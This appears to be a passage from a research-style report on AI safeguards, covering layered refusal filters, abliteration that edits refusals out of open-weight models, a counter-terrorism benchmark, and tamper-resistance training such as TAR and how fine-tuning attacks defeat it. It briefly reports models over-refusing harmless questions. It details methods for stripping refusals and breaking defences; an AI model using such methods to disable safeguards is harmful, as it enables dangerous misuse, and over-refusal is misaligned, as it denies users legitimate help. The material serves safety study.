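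The training data also limit the result. The researchers wanted to imitate a company adapting a guard model to its own field, but Alpaca consists of general instructions with helpful answers, which train a classifier for a different job. A company would more likely use labelled examples of safe and unsafe text, as Anthropic does. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The experiment shows that careless fine-tuning can ruin a guard model, but it doesn't show how fine-tuning on well-chosen data would affect one.

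The researchers reduced the damage by adding a penalty for changes to the activations that separate harmful from harmless prompts. With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the test prompts after fine-tuning, and attacks on WildGuard succeeded 3.6% of the time, less often than before any fine-tuning. Deployers can also avoid some of the risk by not fine-tuning the classifier. With gpt-oss-safeguard, they can change the written policy instead.

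Fine-tuning the main model may change the activations that a probe reads, so a probe needs more attention than a separate classifier. Deployers who rely on a probe should retest it after every round of training.

### What two layers add

How much protection a filter adds to a model's refusals depends on whether the two fail on the same attempts. Suppose, using invented figures, that the refusals let through 10% of harmful attempts and the filter misses 5%. If the failures are independent, the filter misses 5% of what the refusals let through, so 0.5% of attempts succeed. If every attempt the filter misses also gets past the refusals, 5% succeed, the highest share possible with these figures.

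| State of the two layers | Harmful answers per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Both working, independent failures | 5 |
| Both working, failures coincide | 50 |
| Refusals trained away, filter working | 50 |
| Refusals working, filter removed | 100 |
| Both removed | 1,000 |

Fine-tuning a hosted model moves it from one of the first two rows to the third. The number of harmful answers may rise tenfold, but the filter still stops 950 out of 1,000. With downloaded weights, a malicious user can remove both the refusals and the filter. If an honest deployer accidentally weakens a model's refusals, the model falls somewhere between the first row and the third. After training on Alpaca, Llama-2-7b-Chat gave the most harmful kind of answer to 16.1% of test requests. A filter that independently missed 5% of these answers would let through about 8 per 1,000 requests.

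In the third row, the filter misses the same share of attempts after fine-tuning as before. This may be too optimistic, since a customer can also train the model to answer in a code, and disguised data can get past checks on uploads. The result also depends on how good the filter is for the task. At the detection rate that gpt-oss-safeguard achieved on SafePro, about 495 of 1,000 unsafe instructions would get past the filter if the model no longer refused them.

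Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 5%. If the refusals are gone and each attempt has a 5% chance, that rises to about 40%. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers given ten tries at prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a model's input divert it from its task, succeeded about half the time. A deployer can lower these odds by suspending accounts after several blocked requests, but only if the deployer operates the model.

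### Shared blind spots, false alarms and cost

The update calls the layering of imperfect safeguards "defence-in-depth" and illustrates it with slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. But the holes may line up quite often when the filter and the model are closely related. Anthropic made the classifiers around Claude from Claude models. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss, so anyone who uses the two together has a filter and a model with the same pretraining. If one fails on a language or cipher, the other may too.

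Anthropic's tests give some idea of how much each layer adds under attack. Sharma and colleagues took a sample of the prompts from their first programme and tried them on four systems:

| System | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | 16% |
| Model with trained refusals | 14% |
| With an input classifier added | 2% |
| With input and output classifiers added | 0.5% |

Trained refusals stopped about an eighth of the attacks that worked on the unprotected model. The input classifier stopped six sevenths of the rest, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of what remained. The refusals look especially weak here because participants wrote these prompts to get past the whole system, often by making harmful questions sound harmless. That also explains why so few prompts got a harmful answer even from the unprotected model. Refusals would contribute much more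 on plain harmful requests.

Developers can reduce the overlap by using layers that work differently. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less closely with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, although all of them had learned from the same kind of examples. The researchers chose the best mixture using the same attacks as in the comparison, which may slightly overstate its performance, but an equal mixture did almost as well.

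False alarms also add up across layers, and they are more common for some subjects than others. A rise of 0.38 percentage points means 38 more refusals in every 10,000 conversations, but Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise for questions about chemistry, so a chemist may be refused far more often than the average user. Llama Guard, a published classifier, reached 98% accuracy on ordinary harmless prompts in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026). That means up to 20 false alarms per 1,000 prompts, and more if users often ask about subjects that sound dangerous. To reduce false alarms, a deployer can send uncertain cases to a second classifier or a person, or let the filter miss more requests where a miss could do little harm.

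The cost of running classifiers has fallen sharply for a large provider, but a small deployer may still notice it. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion weights, is larger than many of the open models it might protect. OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and expensive. In its own similar system, OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose which content to check more closely, and sometimes runs that check while the user reads the answer. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of its total computing in some recent launches, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

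*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the practice of running the least demanding check first to a 2001 method for finding objects in pictures, in which a quick test discarded most of the image before slower tests began. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. Deployers of open models can build such probes because they have the weights and can read the activations, which customers of a hosted model usually cannot. Deployers would still need good training examples and someone who knows how to test the probes.

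## Models with refusals edited out of the weights, 2024 to 2026

Access to an open-weight model's activations lets a deployer build a probe for harmful requests, but it also lets anyone look for the internal signal that leads the model to refuse, then edit the weights to suppress it. Editing the weights this way is called abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". It involves no further training, so it requires no examples of harmful answers.

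### One direction among thousands

A model's activations at each step form a list of several thousand numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied where these points lay in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Harmful requests landed, on average, in a different place from harmless ones. The line between the two averages gave the researchers a candidate for what they call the refusal direction. How strongly a request activates it is

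$$s = \hat{r} \cdot x$$

where *x* is the list of activations and $\hat{r}$ is the direction, scaled to length one. The linear probes that monitor hosted models compute the same kind of weighted sum.

The researchers changed *s* to test whether a high value causes refusals or only accompanies them. When they erased this component from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful instructions. Adding it to harmless requests made the models refuse those too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

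The same signal may explain how some jailbreaks work. Arditi and colleagues found that appending a particular string of text to harmful requests stopped Qwen 1.8B from refusing them. The string lowered the signal to about the level of a harmless request, while random text of the same length did not. They tested only one such string, on one small model.

The researchers then made the change permanent by editing the weights so that a model could no longer produce the signal. They gave six of the edited models 159 harmful requests, and a classifier judged how many each model carried out:

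| Model | Unedited | Edited, with default system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With Llama 2's default system prompt, which tells the model to answer safely, the edited models still refused most of the requests. But anyone running the model can delete the system prompt as easily as they can leave out a filter, so the last column is the better guide to what downloaded weights will do.

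The edit barely affected general ability. For the largest model in each of the five families, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, and some rose. But all five models scored 1.0 to 3.5 points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover subjects, such as conspiracies and stereotypes, that are close to those models refuse to discuss.

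Removing refusals is cheap because refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place and makes refusing depend heavily on one signal. Suppressing that signal is a small change and doesn't require teaching the model anything new. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost at under $5 for a model with 70 billion weights.

By then, fine-tuning cost about as little as abliteration, so abliteration saved effort more than money. It needs no dataset of harmful answers or working training set-up. Arditi and colleagues thought it lowered the bar only marginally and did not substantially change the risk of publishing weights. They did not discuss what would happen once somebody automated it.

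### Several kinds of refusal, and newer models

Arditi and colleagues called their paper an existence proof. They showed that the direction controls refusal, but they could not determine what it represents inside the model. It might represent something like "harm" or "danger".

Later work suggests that a single direction is a better account of how to control refusals than of how a model represents them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled refusals due to lack of ability or an unclear request. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Removing a direction also left some components of refusal in place.

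If newer safety training spreads refusal across more of the model, editing it out should become harder. Young (2026) tested this in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* on five pairs of older and newer releases from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. He edited every model under the same limits and measured how many of 972 harmful prompts it still refused. After edits that remove directions, the newer releases' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point below their predecessors' to 37 points above. After edits with a newer method that doesn't look for a direction, they ranged from 26 points below to 34 above.

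Only OLMo's increase under the direction-based edits remained clear after Young accounted for variation between runs. Gemma's apparent increase came from prompts asking for malicious code, and it reversed on the public test sets. Someone who tested a single pair of models could therefore have reached either conclusion. Young also gave each edit a fixed amount of searching, so his figures do not show how a newer model would fare against an attacker who searched longer. Some researchers now train models to withstand such edits, but Young's pairs are ordinary releases.

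### Side effects

Fine-tuning a model to comply can make its answers worse, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found that editing refusals out of the weights largely avoids this. Quality tests may still miss changes in how a model makes decisions.

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such changes in a task unrelated to harm. He had a Gemma model and a Qwen model predict each week whether 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall, and gave the same information to abliterated versions of both. The four models made 21,600 predictions in all. The original models never refused the task, so any difference between the versions was a side effect of the edit.

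The abliterated models predicted a market rise more often than the originals did, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Both also used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Stated confidence fell slightly for Gemma and rose for Qwen. None of the models could predict the market, so the added optimism did not reflect better judgement. The same person made both edited models, and the effect might differ with another person's edits.

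Fafuła also found that the edited Gemma came with an outdated file that garbled its instructions. He discarded those results and repeated the test with the correct file. A business that downloads such a model could easily miss this kind of error, because the model still answers.

### From a paper to thousands of models

Abliteration took some expertise at first, but in 2025 the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free tool that automates it. Interest in Heretic grew quickly from February 2026. By May, the hosting site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Abliterated models also outnumbered models on the site that had lost their refusals in other ways, according to researchers at NCITE, a counter-terrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at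 Omaha.

The Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tried the tool in a report carried by the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The tool removed the refusals of Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, and the altered model then answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. The report shows that removing refusals takes little time and skill, but its individual examples don't measure how often altered models comply.

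The most widely repeated figures in the article come from Weidmann. He said people had used his tool to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Weidmann has an interest in showing that his tool is popular, and the article does not describe an independent check. Even an exact count of downloads would not give the number of users, because one person may download several versions or the same version repeatedly.

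Google told the newspaper that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it tests its models before release. Meta declined to comment. GitHub, which hosts the tool's code, said it bans content that directly supports attacks but not code that others might use to cause harm.

In April, Alice had published a larger test, described in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026). The company edited six models and gave each 110 dangerous prompts on subjects including biological weapons, phishing and violent extremism. The original models consistently refused, and the edited versions complied with 96% to 100% of the prompts. Orr, Alice's technology chief, concludes that the strength of the original refusals seems to make no difference. Young's results contradict this as a general rule, since some of the newer models he tested kept far more of their refusals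 than their predecessors did. Alice sells protection against dangerous AI use, so its figures need independent confirmation.

### A benchmark for help with terrorism

Alice's prompts measured whether a model would answer. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of the internet, also tried to measure whether the answers would help. Its director, Adam Hadley, described the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

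The pilot covered 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. They ranged from models with 7 billion weights to the largest models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The testers graded nearly 2,500 responses to requests covering 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse in their classification. Each request came in three versions: the user stated a harmful purpose, gave no purpose or claimed to be a researcher. The models got one attempt at each version, with no jailbreaks or follow-up questions.

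The testers searched the web for the same question, gathered what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded how much more each response helped. Around a third of the responses gave real assistance beyond the search results. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public information, and nine of them gave accurate content that someone could act on.

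| Result of the pilot | Share |
|---|---|
| Full refusals, all models | 57% |
| Warning followed by the requested content, all models | 15% |
| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance when the user claimed to be a researcher | 42% |
| Compliance by the two altered models | 89% and 100% |

The two altered models were community versions of open-weight models, which anyone could download from well-known sites. Their results fit Alice's, but Hadley does not name the models or give scores for the originals, which the pilot also tested. Without those scores, readers can't tell how much of the compliance came from removing refusals. The average for all 27 models is only a rough substitute, because some of the unaltered models may have been quite compliant already.

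The two altered models do not explain the poor overall result. If every model answered the same number of prompts, these two produced about 185 of the responses. Even if all 185 gave meaningful help, the other 25 models must have given it at least about a quarter of the time. Openness does not explain the result either, since the models ranked safest were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, both with all their refusals in place. However, users can edit the refusals out of Falcon3's weights, whereas Anthropic does not release Claude's.

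Hadley calls every figure a lower bound, since real users can rephrase a refused request or ask follow-up questions. That is a fair description of the models' willingness to comply, but the figures may not be a lower bound on the danger. The benchmark counts compliance as a failure even when the user claims to be a researcher, though some who claim this are telling the truth. Graders also compared texts with search results but did not observe whether anyone could use the texts to carry out a plan.

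Tech Against Terrorism (2026), which launched the benchmark at the United Nations on 1 July, argues for controls on how models are distributed and evaluated. It does not want to ban open models. In his article, Hadley asks developers to try removing their own models' refusals before release and to publish the results.

### Answers and harm

These tests show that altered models answer dangerous requests, that some of the answers contain more than a quick search would find, and that almost anyone can obtain such a model. There is very little evidence on whether the answers have caused harm.

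Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 cases in which AI assisted with a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. Hadley does not say how many involved an abliterated model. People have also used ordinary chatbots to plan violence, so AI involvement in a case is not by itself evidence against altered models.

The reports that do concern altered models are anecdotal. According to WXXI News, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. A user of a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to someone who wanted help with scam calls. Several people on X said they made pornography with abliterated models. None of these accounts shows that an attack or fraud succeeded because of the model's answers.

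The lack of evidence of misuse is not very reassuring, because one would expect few known cases now whether misuse was rare or common. These models run on the user's own computer, offline if necessary, so their developers cannot see what people ask. Hadley adds that prosecutions lag behind events by months or years and include only cases that reach a charge.

Compliance rates may also overstate the danger, since removing refusals adds no knowledge. Young cites an experiment in which editing a model raised its rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another experiment, edited models agreed to insert weaknesses into computer code but often failed, and their success depended on their size.

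But some harm would not depend on technical skill. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, worries more about models encouraging users than about the instructions they give. He has seen abliterated models respond cheerfully to the idea of building a bomb. Hadley also fears that small nudges over a long conversation could push an isolated person towards violence, which his benchmark could not measure because it used single questions. Both concerns are plausible, but neither man offers measurements to support them.

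### Access for sale

Most abliterated models are free, but the larger ones need expensive hardware. Abliteration, a Palo Alto start-up named after the technique, runs them on its own servers and sells access. It was advertising this service by May 2026, on a page titled *Uncensored LLM API with developer-owned controls*. The service drew wide attention in September, when the company launched an edited version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, the company says it removed the refusals and left everything else unchanged. Fafuła's experiment gives some reason to doubt that claim, though he did not test this model.

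The company offers a filter in place of trained refusals. Its home page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, describes a "Policy Gateway" in which customers write their own rules. The gateway can allow a request, refuse it, rewrite it, remove sensitive details or pass it to someone for review. For example, a hospital could have it delete patients' names, and a security company could permit requests for attack code for an authorised test.

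The provider of a hosted model usually decides what to block. Here the company keeps the weights on its servers but leaves most of that decision to customers, and a customer who sets no rules gets answers to nearly all harmful requests. Like Stable Diffusion's filter, the gateway is useful to people who want it, such as a business that needs to control its own staff or users, but it does not stop a malicious customer.

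A spokesperson for the company told Gizmodo that its models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. The company is also working on ways to prevent violence, but it has no robust check of customers' identities, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. It advertises "zero retention by default", which presumably means that it does not keep customers' prompts and answers. If so, it cannot check them for misuse later.

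The company says it serves defenders, and lists uses in cybersecurity, testing AI systems for weaknesses by attacking them, content moderation, training data for classifiers, and work for defence contractors. Its co-founder, who goes by Devon, argues that defenders have to reproduce what attackers do and should be able to "move as fast as possible". This is a real need. Anthropic's customers complained that Fable 5, released in June, refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. Police might also use an altered model to simulate a terrorist attack. Some security companies told reporters that such models are valuable to them, though others prefer to fine-tune existing models.

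Weidmann makes a broader case for models without refusals. He compares AI to a search engine, which criminals also use, and objects that a few large companies decide what everyone may ask. In his view, if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

Critics of the service reply that it also sells to attackers. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, likens abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicts people will use them to cause harm. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, expects a grey market in altered copies of other companies' models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations finds it alarming that American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation.

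The defensive argument justifies giving these models to defenders, but the company cannot reliably tell who they are. It could check customers' identities and keep records of risky requests, which would slow some customers down. These measures would not stop anyone with suitable hardware from editing GLM-5.3 themselves, but they would still matter for people without it. Hadley warned about this second group in CTC Sentinel in July, arguing that a model's size is only a practical obstacle, which disappears once someone hosts an altered copy. He imagined this happening in "a permissive jurisdiction", and two months later a company in California was offering such a copy.

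## Training meant to resist tampering, from TAR to the tests of 2026

The maker of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 can't step in when someone edits a copy, so any protection against editing has to be in the weights at release. Several research groups have therefore tried to train models whose safeguards survive later changes to the weights. An attacker who fine-tunes such a model should either fail to remove the safeguards or end up with a model too damaged to use.

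*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced one such method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), in 2024. Several other groups have since retested it.

### How TAR trains a model

TAR was applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mainly to keep it from answering questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking. The method was also tried on refusals.

TAR training began with an ordinary safeguard, which did not have to resist tampering. For dangerous knowledge, this safeguard trained the model until hazardous text produced activations close to random noise, while ordinary text still produced useful ones. This lowered the model's accuracy on biosecurity questions to 27.3%, about what guessing would give, but fine-tuning raised it again, to 61.6% on average.

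The second stage was meant to prevent that recovery. The developers repeated this cycle 750 times:

1. Run a short simulated attack on the current weights, with 64 steps of fine-tuning.
2. Measure how much dangerous ability the attacked version has gained.
3. Work out which change to the attacked version's weights would reduce that ability, and apply the change to the weights from before the attack.
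4. In the same update, correct those weights so that the model keeps its ordinary abilities.

As a formula, the developers look for weights θ that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the average penalty for what the model can do after a simulated attack. The second is the penalty for losing ordinary abilities. The two λs set how much each term counts.

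In step 3, TAR approximates the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so that attack(θ) = θ + Δ, and assumes that a change which helps at θ + Δ also helps at θ. An exact calculation would trace how each original weight affects all 64 updates of the attack, which may not be feasible for a model with billions of weights.

The developers found that the choice of penalty mattered a great deal. An obvious choice is to raise the attacker's training loss, as an earlier method called MLAC did. When they tried this, the model learned to produce an enormous loss in the first few steps of an attack, but the loss soon fell again and the attacker only had to keep going. They had more success with entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

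$$H(p) = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

TAR rewards high entropy on hazardous text after the simulated attack. Entropy is highest when the model gives every token the same probability, so that its prediction carries no information about what comes next. In one of the developers' tests, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 (a probability of about one in a thousand for the correct token) for 1,000 steps, although the training had simulated attacks of only 64 steps.

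The developers compared simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and each increase kept the attacker's loss high for longer. A developer can therefore get more protection by using more compute, though the amount needed becomes a problem for larger models.

### What TAR's developers reported

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The revised version claims resistance to attacks of hundreds of steps. Its main results are averages over 26 attacks in biosecurity and 24 in each of the other two subjects. A model that guesses gets 25% of the questions right.

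| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original model | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| With TAR, before attacks | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| With TAR, after attacks | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Best competing defence, after attacks | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
| General knowledge, original model | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| General knowledge with TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

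On these averages, TAR did far better than any earlier defence the developers tried. It also lowered the model's general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points, before any attack.

When TAR withstood an attack, the attacked model also did badly at everything else. The developers considered this acceptable because preserving the model's abilities is the attacker's problem. But they admitted that honest users could degrade their models in the same way if their training data contained some of the restricted material. Fine-tuning on economics data without such material worked normally, raising the biosecurity model's economics score by five points and its biosecurity score by only two.

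TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the ordinary Llama model gave harmful answers to 72.5% of test prompts on average, compared with 63.9% for the TAR version (the paper's text gives 61.7%). The TAR version also scored 6.3 on a conversation test, down from 8.1.

Another experiment shows how much the method depends on foreseeing the attack. One type of attack had defeated early versions of TAR, leaving accuracy on biosecurity questions at 58.7%. When the developers added a short version of that attack to the simulations, accuracy after the full attack fell to 29.7%. They took this as evidence that they could patch weaknesses as they found them, though they can do so only before a model is released.

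### Two strategies and four templates

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen such defences by how they are meant to stop an attacker. Twelve, including TAR, use "anchoring", which is meant to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three use "self-destruction", which lets the model learn harmful behaviour but is meant to ruin its general ability in the process. Either approach would stop the attacker if it worked, because the attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable.

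The researchers also reduced the fifteen training objectives to four templates. Each template contains an ordinary alignment loss, $L_{\text{align}} = L_s + L_c$, where $L_s$ is low when the model refuses harmful requests and $L_c$ is low when it does ordinary tasks well. The harmful loss $L_h$ measures how badly the model predicts harmful answers, so a successful attack lowers it.

One template makes refusals stable under small changes:

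$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta)$$

Here δ is a disturbance and Δ is the set of disturbances the developer allows for. Training against the worst of them should produce a model that still refuses when slightly disturbed. Vaccine (2024) does this by disturbing the model's activations while the model learns to refuse. The formula does not cover disturbances larger than those in Δ.

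RepNoise (2024) follows a template for removing harmful information:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$$

The minus sign rewards the model for predicting harmful answers badly. RepNoise uses the last term to push the activations that harmful text produces towards random noise, penalising any useful structure in them. If this worked perfectly, those activations would contain no structure for fine-tuning to use.

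TAR belongs to the template that simulates an attack:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta)$$

$R$ penalises whatever the developer doesn't want in the attacked model θ′. Booster (2025), a simpler example, simulates a single harmful step and penalises the resulting fall in $L_h$. CTRAP (2026) uses the same template to make the model self-destruct. It also simulates one harmful step, but then trains the attacked model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token.

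The remaining template couples harmful learning to a loss of ability:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta), \qquad \text{for example } L_{\text{couple}} = \cos(\nabla L_h, \nabla L_c)$$

The example is from SEAM (2026). A gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If an attacker takes a step of size η to lower $L_h$, the capability loss changes by roughly

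$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_h \cdot \nabla L_c$$

When the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative and $L_c$ rises, so the attacker's progress damages the model. But the approximation holds only for small steps, and after enough of them both gradients will have changed.

The paper classifies a method called AntiDote inconsistently, putting it under the first template in its tables but under simulated attacks in its text. Still, the templates make a shared weakness easy to see. Each formula contains a limited model of the attacker, such as a set of disturbances or a simulation of 64 steps. The developer enforces the formula only during training, and the attacker chooses what to do afterwards. Zloczower and colleagues therefore predicted that all four kinds of protection would wear off with enough further training.

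### The same attacks with a different shuffle

Qi and colleagues had earlier found problems with much less effort than longer training takes. They repeated the developers' own attacks on the published RepNoise and TAR models.

A model trained with RepNoise had seemed to keep refusing over 90% of harmful questions even after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. The original tests always presented those examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times, changing only the order. At two of the three learning rates (which set the size of each update), the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

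They did the same with three of the attacks on TAR, using five seeds for each. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third recovered only part of the biosecurity knowledge. In the new runs, each attack produced at least one model that answered over 60% of the questions correctly. The original figures were within the range of the new ones, so the developers had reported them honestly but from too few runs.

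An attacker needs only one successful attempt, and an attack that works one time in five has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

*Representation Noising* (2024), the paper that introduced RepNoise, had already reported in an appendix that the defence's resistance varied with the random seed. The defence held for three passes over the data with one seed, but the same attack broke it in one pass with another. The appendix also reports a stronger attack that defeated the method.

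Comparisons of defences based on a single seed can also mislead. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) proposes a newer defence called BECON. RepNoise had the lower harmful score in two of its tests, so the researchers repeated both with three seeds. In one, RepNoise scored 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON stayed between 24.6 and 27.5 and had the lower average. In the other, the averages were nearly equal.

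The attacks on both defences also became more consistent and more successful when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' own training program with a widely used standard one.

TAR's developers investigated the variation and found that a software library had been overriding their choice of seeds, so their tests had covered only data orders already used in training. After the fix, TAR still withstood 500 steps of nearly all the attacks they tried, but by 1,000 steps the outcome varied from run to run. The retests by Qi and colleagues used 1,000 steps, so they refute the paper's early claims more clearly than its later ones.

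### Knowledge that was still there

RepNoise and TAR did not remove harmful information as they were supposed to, since fine-tuning on unrelated material could bring it back. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to restore much of a RepNoise model's willingness to answer harmful questions. A TAR model regained most of its biosecurity knowledge after training on text that the developers had wanted it to remember.

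Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works partly by making an attack unstable at the start. In some of the failed attacks, the first few updates were so large that they probably damaged the model. When the researchers started the attack with smaller updates, the loss fell smoothly and most of the knowledge came back.

Researchers could extract hazardous knowledge from an early version of TAR without fine-tuning it. The model scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test when they looked only at the probabilities of the four answer letters, but over 45% when they used its normal chat format and read its full answers. TAR's developers traced this to hazardous material in a dataset they had thought was harmless, and the retrained version no longer had the weakness. But Qi and colleagues found that the new version responded poorly to innocent questions about biology.

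They also criticised how the TAR paper summarised its results. Of the 28 attacks in its first version, 20 used the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs fewer computing resources, and those largely broke the defence. Averaging the results can hide such failures. For example, if 26 attacks left a model at 25% accuracy and two restored it to 65%, the average would be about 28%. The defence would appear successful, although any attacker could choose one of the two attacks that work.

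### Six defences over three passes

Zloczower and colleagues left these complications aside and studied only the effect of how long the attacker trained. They applied each of six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) separately to four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They then fine-tuned every defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, at three learning rates. This gave 72 runs, plus 12 on undefended models for comparison. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1, and general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

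In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass over the data, at about the same point as in the undefended model.

The size of the increase varied widely, from 0.022 to 0.520. An increase of 0.022 hardly matters, so "all 72" makes the result sound more uniform than it was. These are some of the outcomes at the highest learning rate:

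| Model and defence | Harmfulness, before and after | General ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 with Vaccine | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| Zephyr with CTRAP | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| Qwen3 with VAA | peak of 0.363, then 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| Zephyr with VAA | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

Vaccine's result on Llama-2 is the worst for a defender, because the attack made the model both more harmful and more capable. On Llama-3.1, the defences made almost no difference in the end. At the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

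In other runs, the attack made the model harmful but also reduced its ability. CTRAP is designed to have this effect, and on Zephyr the model's ability fell by about 13%. That would narrowly exceed the 10% limit that Hossain and colleagues set for a successful attack, although they measured ability with a different test. The model still kept most of its ability, however. VAA was meant as an anchoring defence, but it came closer to self-destruction on Qwen3, where the model's ability fell to near the level of guessing.

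The one clear exception is Vulnerability-Aware Alignment (VAA) on Zephyr, where the model stayed almost harmless at every learning rate. VAA disturbs the weights during safety training and gives extra attention to the examples on which the model does worst. However, the defended Zephyr started with an ability score of 0.425, over a third lower than the ordinary version's 0.664. VAA also did not hold on Qwen3, so the result may be specific to this combination of defence and model.

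Each run used a single seed, which is a weakness given what happened with RepNoise. The tests also used only one harmful dataset, and the six defences did not include TAR or any defence of RepNoise's type. The researchers had to adapt SAM-unlearning, which was originally a method for removing biological knowledge. But most of these limits favour the defences, because a real attacker could try other data, other settings and more passes.

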